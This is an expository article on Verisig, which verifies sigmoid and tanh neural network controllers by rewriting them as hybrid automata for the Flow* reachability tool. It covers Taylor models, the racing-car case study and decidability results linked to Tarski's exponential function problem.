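# Verisig: verifying sigmoid and tanh neural network controllers as hybrid systems

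## The verification problem and the tools available before 2018

Verisig is a method and software tool for proving that a physical system controlled by a neural network stays safe or reaches its goal. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced it in *Verisig* (2018), and the same group published reworked versions in 2020 and 2021. It handles networks built from two smooth functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The work belongs to both control theory, the study of how machines respond to commands over time, and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and machines.

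Engineers mostly check a controller by running it many times, but each run covers one starting position, and a car can start from infinitely many. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, a search for one run that breaks the rules, from verification, a proof that every run obeys them. Falsification is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Verisig does verification by reachability analysis. It computes a set that contains every state the system can reach and checks that set against the rules.

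### The closed loop

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), for example, models a small racing car that drives at constant throttle along hallways with right-angle turns. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to the walls along rays that fan out over 270 degrees. Ten times a second, a neural network converts these distances into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees.

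The car itself is the plant, the physical system under control. Four numbers describe its state: position x₁ and x₂, speed x₃ and heading x₄. With u for the steering angle and a dot for the rate of change over time, the model reads

ẋ₁ = x₃ cos x₄,  ẋ₂ = x₃ sin x₄,  ẋ₃ = −1.633 x₃ + 3.919,  ẋ₄ = x₃ tan u / 0.45.

The car's speed levels off at 2.4 metres per second, so it travels at most 24 centimetres between steering commands. The modellers left out the car's small sideways slip because its formula contains an arctangent, which most verification tools cannot handle. They saw no significant loss of accuracy in the model's predictions.

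The controller has no direct access to the state. It receives measurements y = g(x), here the distances along the rays, and each distance is the gap to a wall divided by the cosine of an angle. If h stands for the network and T for the sampling period of 0.1 seconds, the steering obeys

u(t) = h(y(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ + T, where tₖ = kT.

Between samples, the wheels stay at the same angle while the car keeps moving. The car's new position changes the next scan, which changes the steering, which changes the position. The plant and controller together form the closed-loop system.

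The network is of the feedforward kind, a chain of layers in which each layer takes its input from the one before. A hidden layer computes

hᵢ(y) = a(Wᵢy + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ a list of offsets, and a a fixed activation function that acts on each entry (each neuron) separately. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The function tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) has the same S-shape and runs from −1 to 1. By convention the last layer has no activation function, though the racing car's networks end in a tanh, scaled by 15 to give degrees. An n × k network has n hidden layers of k neurons each. The smallest controllers in the racing study were 2 × 64 networks with 21 rays as input, which comes to some 5,600 weights and offsets. Training has fixed all of these before verification begins.

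Two questions about such a system are whether it is safe and whether it reaches its goal. Both concern its reachable set, which is all the states it can be in at a given time, starting from any state in an initial set X₀. The system is safe if the reachable set never touches a forbidden region. In the racing study, X₀ was a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway, and the car must not come within 0.3 metres of a wall during a run of 7 seconds, or 70 steering commands. The system reaches its goal if the whole reachable set ends up inside a target region. In Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, an underpowered car has to get to the top of a hill from every permitted starting point.

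Nobody can compute these sets exactly for a system like the car, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set but may be larger. If the over-approximation avoids the walls or fits inside the target, the true set does too.

Whether a steering network's output is acceptable depends on where the car is and how it got there. A steering angle of ten degrees to the right is correct at a corner but causes a crash if applied a second too early. Checking the network by itself would be simpler than checking the closed loop, but Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues observe in *Verisig 2.0* that it is unclear, in general, what requirement on the network alone would guarantee that the loop is safe.

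### Hybrid automata

The car moves smoothly, while its steering angle changes in jumps. The usual mathematical model for such a system is the hybrid automaton, which Henzinger (1996) explains in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* using a thermostat as an example.

The thermostat has one variable, the temperature x, and two modes, Off and On. The temperature falls according to ẋ = −0.1x in Off and rises according to ẋ = 5 − 0.1x in On. Each mode has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. The invariant is x ≥ 18 in Off and x ≤ 22 in On. Each jump between modes has a guard, the condition under which the jump may happen. The heater may come on when x < 19 and may go off when x > 21. The system starts in Off at 20 degrees.

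A guard permits a jump but does not force it. The system must jump only when staying in its current mode would violate the invariant. From 20 degrees with the heater off, the temperature follows 20·exp(−0.1t), falling to 19 after 0.51 time units and to 18 after 1.05. The heater can come on at any moment in between. After exactly one time unit, the room may be anywhere from 18.1 degrees, if the heater is still off, to nearly 20.5, if it came on as early as possible. So even a single starting state can lead to a reachable set more than two degrees wide.

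A jump may also have a reset, which gives variables new values. Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, gives the example of a bouncing ball. When the ball's height is zero and its velocity v is negative, a jump replaces v with −0.8v, so the ball rebounds more slowly. A hybrid automaton consists of finitely many modes, a list of real-valued variables, a set of initial states, a differential equation and an invariant for every mode, and a guard and a reset for every jump.

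The racing car fits this form with one extra variable, a clock that runs at rate 1. When the clock reaches 0.1 seconds, a jump resets it to zero and sets the steering angle to h(g(x)). The laser scan adds branches because the formula for a ray depends on which wall the ray hits. Near a turn there are four candidate walls, so a set of possible car positions can split into several cases that a verifier has to follow separately.

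No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether the automaton can reach a given state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, traced the boundary between classes of automata that have such an algorithm and classes that cannot have one. Automata with nonlinear equations like the car's fall well outside the solvable classes, so practical tools compute over-approximations of their reachable states over a limited time.

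### Taylor models

A computer needs a finite way to represent a set of states. Intervals require the least computation. To add two intervals, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends, and to multiply them, one takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. Intervals can overestimate the range of an expression because they don't track how its terms depend on each other. In an example from Chen, x − x² ranges from −2 to 0.25 for x between −1 and 1, but interval arithmetic computes the ranges of x and x² separately and gives [−2, 1].

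A Taylor model keeps the formula and puts only the error into an interval. Let f be a function on a box D. A Taylor model of f of order k is a pair (p, I) that meets two conditions. The polynomial p, of degree at most k, agrees with f at the centre of D in its value and in all derivatives up to order k. The interval I, known as the remainder, is wide enough that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. For eˣ on [−1, 1], an order-4 model is

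(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24, [−0.02266, 0.02266]).

The remainder follows from Taylor's theorem, which bounds the error here by e/5!.

Addition acts on the two parts separately:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂).

Multiplication has to account for each error interval multiplied by the other polynomial, and for the two errors multiplied together. Writing Int(p) for an interval that contains all values of p on D, the rule is

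(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂).

Suppose we multiply the Taylor models (1 + x, [−0.1, 0.1]) and (2 − x, [−0.2, 0.2]) for x in [−1, 1]. The product of the polynomials is 2 + x − x². The two original polynomials have ranges [0, 2] and [1, 3], so the three error terms are [0, 2]·[−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.4, 0.4], [1, 3]·[−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.3, 0.3], and [−0.1, 0.1]·[−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.02, 0.02]. They add up to a remainder of [−0.72, 0.72].

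Polynomial degrees grow with every multiplication, so tools fix a maximum order and move higher-order terms into the remainder. With a maximum order of 1, the term −x² in this example adds its range, [−1, 0], to the remainder, and the result becomes (2 + x, [−1.72, 0.72]).

The width of the remainder depends heavily on how one computes Int(p), the interval bound on a polynomial p. Chen multiplies −x + x² by 1 + 2x − x² for x between 2 and 4, with an error of ±0.1 on each, and keeps terms up to order 2. Computed directly, the product has a remainder 413 wide. Substituting x = 3 + y first, so that y runs from −1 to 1, reduces the width to about 23. The functions are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the bounding.

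### Flow* and the flowpipe

Berz and Makino developed Taylor models and used them to enclose the solutions of differential equations. *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, extended the technique to systems with guards and jumps. Every version of Verisig runs on their program, Flow*. Flow* outputs a flowpipe, which is a sequence of Taylor models, each covering the reachable states over a short time interval.

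To build a link, Flow* needs a polynomial for the solution of an equation ẋ = F(x) that it usually cannot solve in closed form. One way to get it is Picard iteration. The solution that starts from x₀ satisfies

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ F(x(s)) ds,

so one can put a guess for x into the right-hand side and read off a better guess on the left. Chen and colleagues work through ẋ = 1 + x² with x₀ anywhere in [0, 0.5] and t in [0, 0.1], keeping terms up to degree 4:

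g₀ = x₀
 
g₁ = x₀ + t + x₀²t
 
g₂ = x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3

Another round returns g₂ again, so the polynomial is finished. Because it is a formula in both x₀ and t, it covers every starting value and every moment of the slice.

Flow* finds the remainder by guessing an interval and testing it. Suppose the guess is [−0.01, 0.01]. Flow* adds this interval to the polynomial and applies the Picard step again, now in Taylor-model arithmetic. For this equation, the result is the same polynomial with a remainder of about [−0.0013, 0.0051]. Because the new interval lies inside the guess, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution lies inside the model. Otherwise, Flow* would have had to widen the guess or shorten the time slice. This equation has an exact solution, tan(t + arctan x₀), and the polynomial is never more than 0.0018 below it, which is within the bound.

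Setting t to the end of the slice gives the initial set for the next one, and the process repeats. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables can have 1,820 terms, so Flow* regularly moves the tiny ones into the remainder to keep the computation manageable.

For each link, Flow* also checks whether any state in it satisfies a guard, using a combination of two techniques. Domain contraction cuts away the starting values and times for which the guard cannot hold. In the thermostat, a link that covers the first time unit of cooling meets the guard x < 19 only from t = 0.51, so Flow* discards the earlier part and carries the rest through the jump. Range over-approximation converts the Taylor model into a simpler shape with flat sides, intersects that shape with the guard, and converts the result back. After the jump, Flow* applies the reset to the surviving set and starts a new chain in the new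 mode.

The user gives Flow* the automaton, a time limit, a maximum number of jumps and an unsafe set. In the paper that presents the tool, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan report on a model of automatic insulin dosing with four variables and nine modes. Flow* proved the model safe over 360 simulated minutes. This took 1,655 seconds with a fixed step and polynomial order, and 212 seconds with a longer step and adaptive orders. Few other tools could handle nonlinear hybrid systems. These automata were small, however, whereas a 2 × 64 network alone has 128 neurons.

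### Why a failed proof does not mean an unsafe system

Over-approximation errors accumulate. The error added when a tool repeatedly encloses a set in a simpler shape is called the wrapping effect. For example, suppose a system rotates a square by 45 degrees at each step, and a tool can store only upright boxes. After one step, the tilted square needs a box with twice its area. The next step rotates that box, and the area doubles again. After ten steps, the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set, which has not grown.

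Taylor models suffer less from the wrapping effect because the polynomial can follow a tilted or curved set. However, the remainder is still a box, and every multiplication bounds a polynomial p by an interval Int(p). Much of Verisig 2.0, the 2021 version, consists of techniques for slowing the growth of the resulting error.

A closed loop makes the error grow by feeding it back. When a wall is one metre to the side of the racing car and a ray meets it 75 degrees from the perpendicular, the ray measures 3.86 metres. If the heading is uncertain by one degree either way, the distance can be anything from 3.63 to 4.13 metres. The network receives that range as its input and produces a range of steering angles, which widens the set of possible headings at the next sample.

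If the computed set does not overlap the forbidden region, the safety proof is complete. If it does overlap, either a real run enters the region or only the extra states added by over-approximation do. The computation cannot distinguish these cases, so Chen treats the system's safety as unknown. In the Verisig 2.0 experiments, Ivanov and colleagues likewise enter "Unknown" wherever a tool's approximation error was too large to settle the property. Proving a system unsafe requires an actual run that enters the region.

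More computation can sometimes turn an unknown result into a proof. The user can shorten the time steps, raise the order of the polynomials, or split the initial set into pieces and verify each one separately. Ivanov and colleagues split the racing car's 20-centimetre strip in this way. Splitting takes little computation when only one variable is uncertain at the start, but ten pieces along each of four variables require 10,000 separate proofs.

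### Verifying neural networks before 2018

Before 2018, researchers could already prove some properties of neural networks in isolation. Ivanov and colleagues describe two approaches. The first used statistical learning theory to bound a network's average error on new data, but tight bounds were hard to get for networks with thousands of inputs and millions of parameters. The second analysed a particular trained network using one of two kinds of solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, while mixed-integer linear programming solvers optimise over linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers.

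Both relied on a different activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns max{0, w} for an input w. Its graph consists of two straight pieces. Suppose w certainly lies between −M and M. A solver can then express z = max{0, w} with a variable b that may only be 0 or 1 and four linear inequalities:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ w,  z ≤ Mb,  z ≤ w + M(1 − b).

The constraints force z = w when b = 1 and z = 0 when b = 0. With one b per neuron, the whole network becomes a system of linear constraints, and the solver searches the permitted range for an input whose output violates the requirement. If it can rule out every combination of b values, the requirement holds. A network with two layers of 64 neurons has 2¹²⁸ combinations in principle, so solvers rule out large groups at once. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the tools of the time could handle networks with several layers and a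 few hundred neurons per layer.

The earlier tools required both the requirement being checked and the constraints on the input to be linear. They could check, for example, whether the steering angle stays below five degrees for all scans close to a given one. They could not handle the car's dynamics, because the equation ẋ₁ = x₃ cos x₄ multiplies a speed by the cosine of a heading, and no finite number of linear pieces reproduces that product exactly. The tools could handle only special plants, notably linear ones that move in discrete time steps. One could train a ReLU network to imitate the plant and verify the two networks together, but Ivanov and colleagues object that it is not clear how properties of the imitation relate to those of the real plant.

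In principle, one could also alternate between the two kinds of tool, using a network solver to bound the steering angle for the current set of scans and Flow* to compute the car's motion under that range of angles. But this loses the information about which angle goes with which position. The calculation therefore also allows a car near the left wall to steer left, even though the network would steer it right, and the computed set of states grows at each of the 70 commands.

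Verisig avoids the handover by encoding the network in the hybrid automaton. This works because the sigmoid is the solution of a simple differential equation, which Flow* can process like any other.

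## 2018: a sigmoid network rewritten as a hybrid automaton

Flow* works on differential equations, guards and resets, while a trained network consists of weighted sums and sigmoids. The weighted sums are easy to translate because a reset can set each variable to any linear combination of the variables. The sigmoid is harder to translate, and Ivanov and colleagues handled it with a differential equation.

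### One neuron as a differential equation

The derivative of σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)². Since 1 − σ(z) equals e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the derivative has a shorter form:

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

The slope of the sigmoid at any point depends only on its height there. If z were time, this relation would be an ordinary differential equation with a quadratic right-hand side, which Flow* can easily handle.

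But z is the neuron's input, and using it as time causes trouble. A neuron with input 2 would have to run for two time units and its neighbour with input 0.3 for 0.3 units, so the neurons of a layer would finish at different moments. A neuron with a negative input would have to run backwards. Ivanov and colleagues instead let every neuron run for exactly one unit of an artificial time t, and let the input set the speed. For an input x they define a proxy function

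g(t, x) = σ(tx) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗˣ).

As t goes from 0 to 1, the product tx goes from 0 to x. The chain rule gives the rate of change in t, and the two ends follow from the formula:

ġ = x·g·(1 − g),  g(0, x) = 0.5,  g(1, x) = σ(x).

With x = 2, g starts at 0.5, passes 0.731 at t = 0.5 and reaches σ(2) = 0.881 at t = 1. With x = −1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.269. Only the value at t = 1 has meaning in the network.

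The value of x stays constant during the run, but a verifier may be given only a range for it. Flow* then treats x as a variable whose rate of change is zero and whose initial value can be anywhere in that range. If the range is [1, 2], the reachable set of g at t = 1 is [0.731, 0.881], the image of [1, 2] under the sigmoid.

The treatment of tanh is almost identical. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(z), so the proxy function tanh(tx) obeys

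ġ = x(1 − g²),  g(0, x) = 0,  g(1, x) = tanh(x).

Because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, rescaling the weights and offsets of any tanh network turns it into a sigmoid network. Results proved for one therefore carry over to the other.

### From a network to an automaton

For a network with n hidden layers of k sigmoid neurons each, a linear last layer and a single output u, the automaton has one mode for each hidden layer, plus a starting mode that loads the input and a final mode that holds the output. For each neuron position j, the variable vⱼ holds the neuron's current value g, and sⱼ holds its weighted sum, which is the constant x in the equation above. (Ivanov and colleagues write xᴾ for the list of vⱼ and xᴶ for the list of sⱼ.) The other two variables are the artificial clock t and the output u.

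In the table, v and s stand for the whole lists, an arrow marks a reset, and products of lists go entry by entry.

| Mode | While in the mode | Jumps when | Reset at the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | v, s and u stay still | t = 0, at once | s ← W₁v + b₁, v ← 0.5, t ← 0 |
| qᵢ, for i from 1 to n − 1 | v̇ = s·v·(1 − v), ṫ = 1 | t = 1 | s ← Wᵢ₊₁v + bᵢ₊₁, v ← 0.5, t ← 0 |
| qₙ | v̇ = s·v·(1 − v), ṫ = 1 | t = 1 | u ← Wₙ₊₁v + bₙ₊₁, t ← 0 |
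| qₙ₊₁ | everything stays still | never | none |

At the start, v holds the network's input. The jump out of q₀ uses this input to compute the first hidden layer's weighted sums and sets every v to 0.5, the starting value for each sigmoid. All resets in a jump happen simultaneously and use the values from before the jump.

The definition printed in the 2018 paper has two errors, corrected in this table, that don't affect the idea. It uses the weights of layer i for the jump from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁, which needs those of layer i + 1. It also leaves t at 1 on entry to the last mode, whose invariant requires t ≤ 0.

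Unlike the thermostat, the network automaton must jump at a fixed time. In each hidden-layer mode, the invariant is t ≤ 1 and the guard is t = 1, so the jump happens at exactly t = 1. Each starting point therefore has exactly one run.

The automaton has n + 2 modes and 2k variables, plus t and u. Ivanov and colleagues give the size as L + 1 modes and 2N states, where L is the number of layers, including the linear output layer, and N is the number of neurons per layer. A 2 × 64 network becomes an automaton with 4 modes and 130 variables. A 10 × 64 network needs 12 modes but still only 130 variables, because every layer reuses them. A network whose output neuron also has a tanh, like those of the racing car, needs one more mode.

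Induction over the layers proves that the automaton and the network agree. Let I be the set of possible inputs. After the jump out of q₀, s contains the weighted sums of the first layer, so at t = 1 in mode q₁ each v equals the sigmoid of its sum, and the set of possible v is exactly h₁(I). Now suppose that at t = 1 in mode qᵢ the set of possible v is exactly the image of I under the first i layers. The jump to qᵢ₊₁ applies the weights and offsets of layer i + 1, and one more unit of artificial time applies the sigmoids, so at t = 1 in mode qᵢ₊₁ the set is exactly the image of I under the first i + 1 layers. The last jump applies the final linear layer, so the reachable set of u in the last mode is exactly h(I).

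The same construction works for networks with several outputs, using one u variable for each output. Ivanov and colleagues say it also works for convolutional, residual and recurrent networks.

### A network with two neurons

The 2018 paper illustrates the construction with a network of two inputs and one hidden layer:

h₁ = σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1),  h₂ = σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2),  u = 3h₁ + 5h₂,

where y₁ lies in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2]. The automaton has three modes and the variables v₁, v₂, s₁, s₂, t and u.

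In q₀, v₁ holds y₁ and v₂ holds y₂. The first jump sets s₁ = 0.3v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1, which lies in [0.9, 1.4], and s₂ = 0.1v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.2, which lies in [0.9, 1.5]. It also resets v₁ and v₂ to 0.5. In q₁, v₁ and v₂ increase at rates that depend on s₁ and s₂, respectively. At t = 1, v₁ lies between σ(0.9) = 0.711 and σ(1.4) = 0.802, and v₂ lies between 0.711 and σ(1.5) = 0.818. The second jump sets u = 3v₁ + 5v₂.

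All the weights are positive and the sigmoid is increasing, so u is smallest when both inputs are smallest and largest when both are largest. The exact range of u is therefore [h(2, 1), h(3, 2)], or about [5.688, 6.494]. The automaton's reachable set for u is the same interval.

In this example, bounding each neuron separately and adding the results gives the correct range, because both neurons reach their extremes at the same input. This stops working when the output weights have opposite signs. If the second output weight is −5 instead of 5, bounding the neurons separately gives [−1.955, −1.148]. The true range is [−1.760, −1.350], about half as wide, because no single input makes h₁ smallest and h₂ largest. In the automaton, s₁ and s₂ are both functions of the same y₁ and y₂, and the Taylor models that Flow* computes can preserve this dependence through the jumps.

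### Joining the network to the plant

Once the network is an automaton, it can be combined with the plant into one larger automaton. The journal article *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021), which also introduced the Taylor-model version of the tool, explains how their clocks work together. The network's clock t is local to the network, while the plant's clock measures physical time and does not advance in the network modes.

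For the racing car, one control cycle goes like this:

- In the driving mode, the car's four variables follow their differential equations and the physical clock runs from 0 to 0.1 seconds.
- A jump resets the physical clock and writes the laser distances, computed from the car's position and heading, into the network's v variables.
- In the network modes, position, speed, heading and physical clock all have rate zero, while the v variables run through one layer after another.
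- The last jump writes u into the steering angle and returns to the driving mode.

A 2 × 64 controller with a tanh output needs three units of artificial time per command. Over the 70 commands of a run, Flow* integrates 210 units of artificial time for 7 seconds of driving.

Ivanov and colleagues note in a footnote that freezing the car while the network runs amounts to assuming that the network computes its output instantly. A model that included the delay would keep the car moving under the old steering angle until the new one is ready.

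With a single automaton, Flow* can express both the car's position and its steering angle as polynomials in the same starting values. This preserves the link between position and angle, which alternating between two tools would lose.

### Where the error comes in

The translation adds no error of its own. The automaton computes exactly the function that the network defines, and whatever is too large in the final answer comes from the way Flow* bounds the automaton's reachable set. (A deployed network rounds its sigmoids in floating-point arithmetic, and the automaton models the ideal function.)

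One neuron is enough to see how the error enters. Picard iteration on ġ = x·g·(1 − g) with the initial guess 0.5 gives

g₁ = 0.5 + xt/4

g₂ = 0.5 + xt/4 − x³t³/48.

These are the first terms of the Taylor series of σ(tx). For x = 2 and t = 1, the second polynomial gives 0.833, while the true value is 0.881, so one polynomial fits poorly over the whole unit of time. Flow* divides the unit into short slices. Over a first slice of length 0.1, the polynomial is off by less than one millionth. The remainder covers this error and carries over from each slice to the next.

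At the end of the layer, the reset multiplies each remainder by a weight and adds the results. In the two-neuron network, an error of ±0.001 in each neuron becomes ±0.008 in u. In a deeper network, this error enters the next layer's s variables, where it affects the speed of every neuron.

Ivanov and colleagues expected the error to stay small because the sigmoid's equation is only mildly nonlinear, and they report no large approximation errors in their experiments. They had no bound on the error and left finding one to future work. They also noted that Flow*, a general-purpose program, does not use the fact that the sigmoid's equation is quadratic and its solutions are monotone, and they expected a specialised tool to be faster and more precise.

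### Exact answers and exponentials

When Flow* returns "unknown", a better tool might be able to settle the question, or no algorithm might be able to. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers yes or no to every question in the class. Ivanov and colleagues studied whether it is decidable, for the network on its own, that all outputs meet a requirement when the inputs satisfy given conditions. Their results do not automatically extend to the closed loop, because the racing car's equations contain sines and cosines, and the theory of the real numbers with both the exponential and the sine function is undecidable.

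If the network had no exponentials, an old result would answer the question. Around 1950, the logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether a statement about real numbers is true, provided the statement is built from polynomial equations and inequalities, "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". An example is "there exists an x with x² − 2 = 0". Linear requirements on a ReLU network can be written as such statements, because its neurons need only linear constraints and case distinctions.

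The sigmoid needs the exponential function as well. To write a sigmoid network as a statement, one gives each neuron a variable h and the constraint

h·(1 + exp(−x)) = 1,

where x is the neuron's weighted sum. For the two-neuron network, the claim that the output never falls below 5.6 becomes: for all y₁, y₂, h₁, h₂ and u, if the inputs lie in their ranges, both neuron constraints hold and u = 3h₁ + 5h₂, then u ≥ 5.6. Rational weights cause no difficulty, because extra variables absorb the denominators. With y₁ = 10z₁ and y₂ = 10z₂, the sum 0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ becomes 3z₁ + 2z₂. Any number of layers works in the same way, so verifying a sigmoid network with rational weights and offsets always comes down to deciding a statement in arithmetic with exponentials.

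Whether such statements are decidable is Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that they are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. D'Aquino and Eterović still treat the conjecture as unproved in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026). It states that if complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then some n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ) satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

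The case z₁ = 1, z₂ = πi shows how strong the conjecture is. The four numbers are 1, πi, e and −1, so the conjecture would imply that no such polynomial equation connects e and π. Nobody has yet proved even that e + π is irrational.

Number theory matters here because an algorithm has to recognise when two expressions with exponentials are equal. Calculating digits can show that two numbers differ, but no finite number of matching digits proves them equal. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, such equalities occur only for algebraic reasons, which an algorithm can find. According to *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024), Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it finishes, and any answer it gives is correct whether or not the conjecture holds.

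Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a newer, simpler proof with the same structure in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. They show that, if Schanuel's conjecture holds, a short list of axioms is enough to prove or disprove every statement about real numbers with exponentials. The axioms include the rule that the exponential function is its own derivative. A program can then decide any such statement by going through all possible proofs from the axioms until it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation.

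### How hard the general question is

The reduction shows that verifying sigmoid networks is no harder than Tarski's problem. It might be much easier, since networks produce statements of a restricted form. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) credit Ivanov and colleagues with a similar technique for this direction, then prove the converse for a wider set of networks. They show that an algorithm able to verify every network whose neurons use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or NLReLU, defined as τ(x) = ln(max{0, x} + 1), would also solve Tarski's problem.

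Their proof builds the logarithm from the activation functions. A verification question may require that a neuron's output be x and ask for its input, so inverse functions are available for free. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2 tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

τ(x) = ln(1 + x).

Subtracting the middle line from the top one and adding the last gives ln x. For x ≥ 1, τ(x − 1) already equals ln x. Logarithms make it possible to multiply, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b, and a case distinction handles the other signs. Inverting the logarithm gives the exponential function.

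Quantifiers are the remaining obstacle. A verification problem is to determine whether some input breaks a requirement, whereas Tarski's statements can alternate "for all" and "there exists" any number of times. Wilkie had shown that every formula in arithmetic with exponentials is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues know of no method for finding that formula. They avoid the difficulty by using exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of exp(x). Macintyre and Wilkie had given a method for that case and shown that deciding it is enough to solve Tarski's problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) contains a shorter proof for a richer language, in which requirements on networks may alternate quantifiers freely, and describes Tarski's problem as still open.

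The result doesn't fully cover Verisig's sigmoid and tanh networks, because its construction of the logarithm needs NLReLU, an activation function few people use. Isac and colleagues say they plan to remove this requirement. Until someone does, the theorem doesn't settle whether verifying sigmoid and tanh networks alone is as hard as solving Tarski's problem. It does explain why researchers have no exact algorithm for the larger class. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for networks with smooth activation functions.

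### One hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues also have a result that does not depend on Schanuel's conjecture. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose inputs each lie in an interval, and the proof removes the exponentials by substitution. In the two-neuron network, the constraint on the first neuron is

h₁·(1 + exp(−0.3y₁ − 0.2y₂ − 0.1)) = 1.

Let Y₁ = exp(−y₁/10) and Y₂ = exp(−y₂/10). The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the constraints on the two neurons become

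h₁·(1 + e⁻⁰·¹ Y₁³Y₂²) = 1,  h₂·(1 + e⁻⁰·² Y₁Y₂⁵) = 1.

The inputs no longer appear in the exponents, leaving polynomials in Y₁, Y₂, h₁ and h₂. Because the exponential function is monotone, y₁ runs over [2, 3] exactly when Y₁ runs over [e⁻⁰·³, e⁻⁰·²], and similarly for Y₂. A network with negative weights would produce negative powers of Y₁, which one replaces with powers of a new variable Z₁ satisfying Y₁Z₁ = 1. Dividing by 10 clears the denominators of the weights, and the general proof divides by d₀, the product of all the denominators.

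Tarski's algorithm would now work if the constants were rational, but they are numbers like e⁻⁰·¹. The theorem therefore assumes that exp(b) is rational for every offset b of the hidden layer, and that exp(α/d₀) and exp(β/d₀) are rational for every input interval [α, β].

Ordinary networks do not meet this assumption. Lambert proved in the eighteenth century that e raised to any nonzero rational power is irrational. Offsets stored in a computer are rational numbers, so exp(b) is rational only if b is zero. Likewise, an input interval with rational ends qualifies only if both ends are zero. The two-neuron example violates both conditions. The journal version makes the problem worse by requiring both rational parameters and offsets that are logarithms of rational numbers, which, taken literally, forces every offset in the hidden layer to be zero.

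In 2018, Ivanov and colleagues called the assumption mild because one can make it hold by changing a network's parameters by an arbitrarily small amount. This is correct. For example, replacing the offset 0.1 with ln 1.10517 shifts it by less than a millionth. But the proof then applies to a slightly different network, so one has to add a margin for the difference, and the proof may fail with that margin if the real network only barely meets its requirement. In the journal version, Ivanov and colleagues concede that the assumption may look contrived and reply that one can satisfy it by widening the input intervals a little. This is sound for the intervals, since a requirement that holds on a larger set of inputs also holds on the smaller set inside it, but it does not change the offsets.

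The theorem can still be proved for networks whose weights, offsets and interval endpoints are all rational, by an argument that neither paper uses. In that case, every constant that causes trouble is a whole-number power of a single number c = exp(1/K), with K a whole number. In the example K = 10, and the constants are c⁻¹, c⁻² and c⁻³. If a variable replaces c, Tarski's algorithm can eliminate all the other variables, leaving a condition on that variable alone, made of polynomials with integer coefficients. Hermite proved in 1873 that e is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, and it follows that c is not either. So each nonzero polynomial in the condition is positive or negative at c, and calculating c to enough digits shows which. The algorithm always finishes and needs no conjecture. Isac and colleagues cite the one-layer theorem without its assumption, which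 is harmless for rational networks with rational input intervals.

The substitution fails from the second hidden layer on, where the exponents contain the first layer's outputs h₁ and h₂. These outputs also appear outside the exponentials, and no change of variables turns both kinds of term into polynomials. The theorem therefore does not apply to the controllers that Ivanov and colleagues verified in the same paper, which have two hidden layers. They consider a single hidden layer "not too restrictive", since such networks can approximate any continuous function.

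### Answers with a tolerance

The exact question is hard in borderline cases, where the output touches the limit without crossing it. Accepting a small tolerance δ removes this difficulty. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) considers algorithms that answer either that the statement "some state breaks the rule" is false, or that it becomes true when its constraints are loosened by δ. The first answer is a proof, while the second may be a false alarm caused by the loosening. When every variable lies in a bounded range, an algorithm exists that always finishes, even with exponentials, sines and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations.

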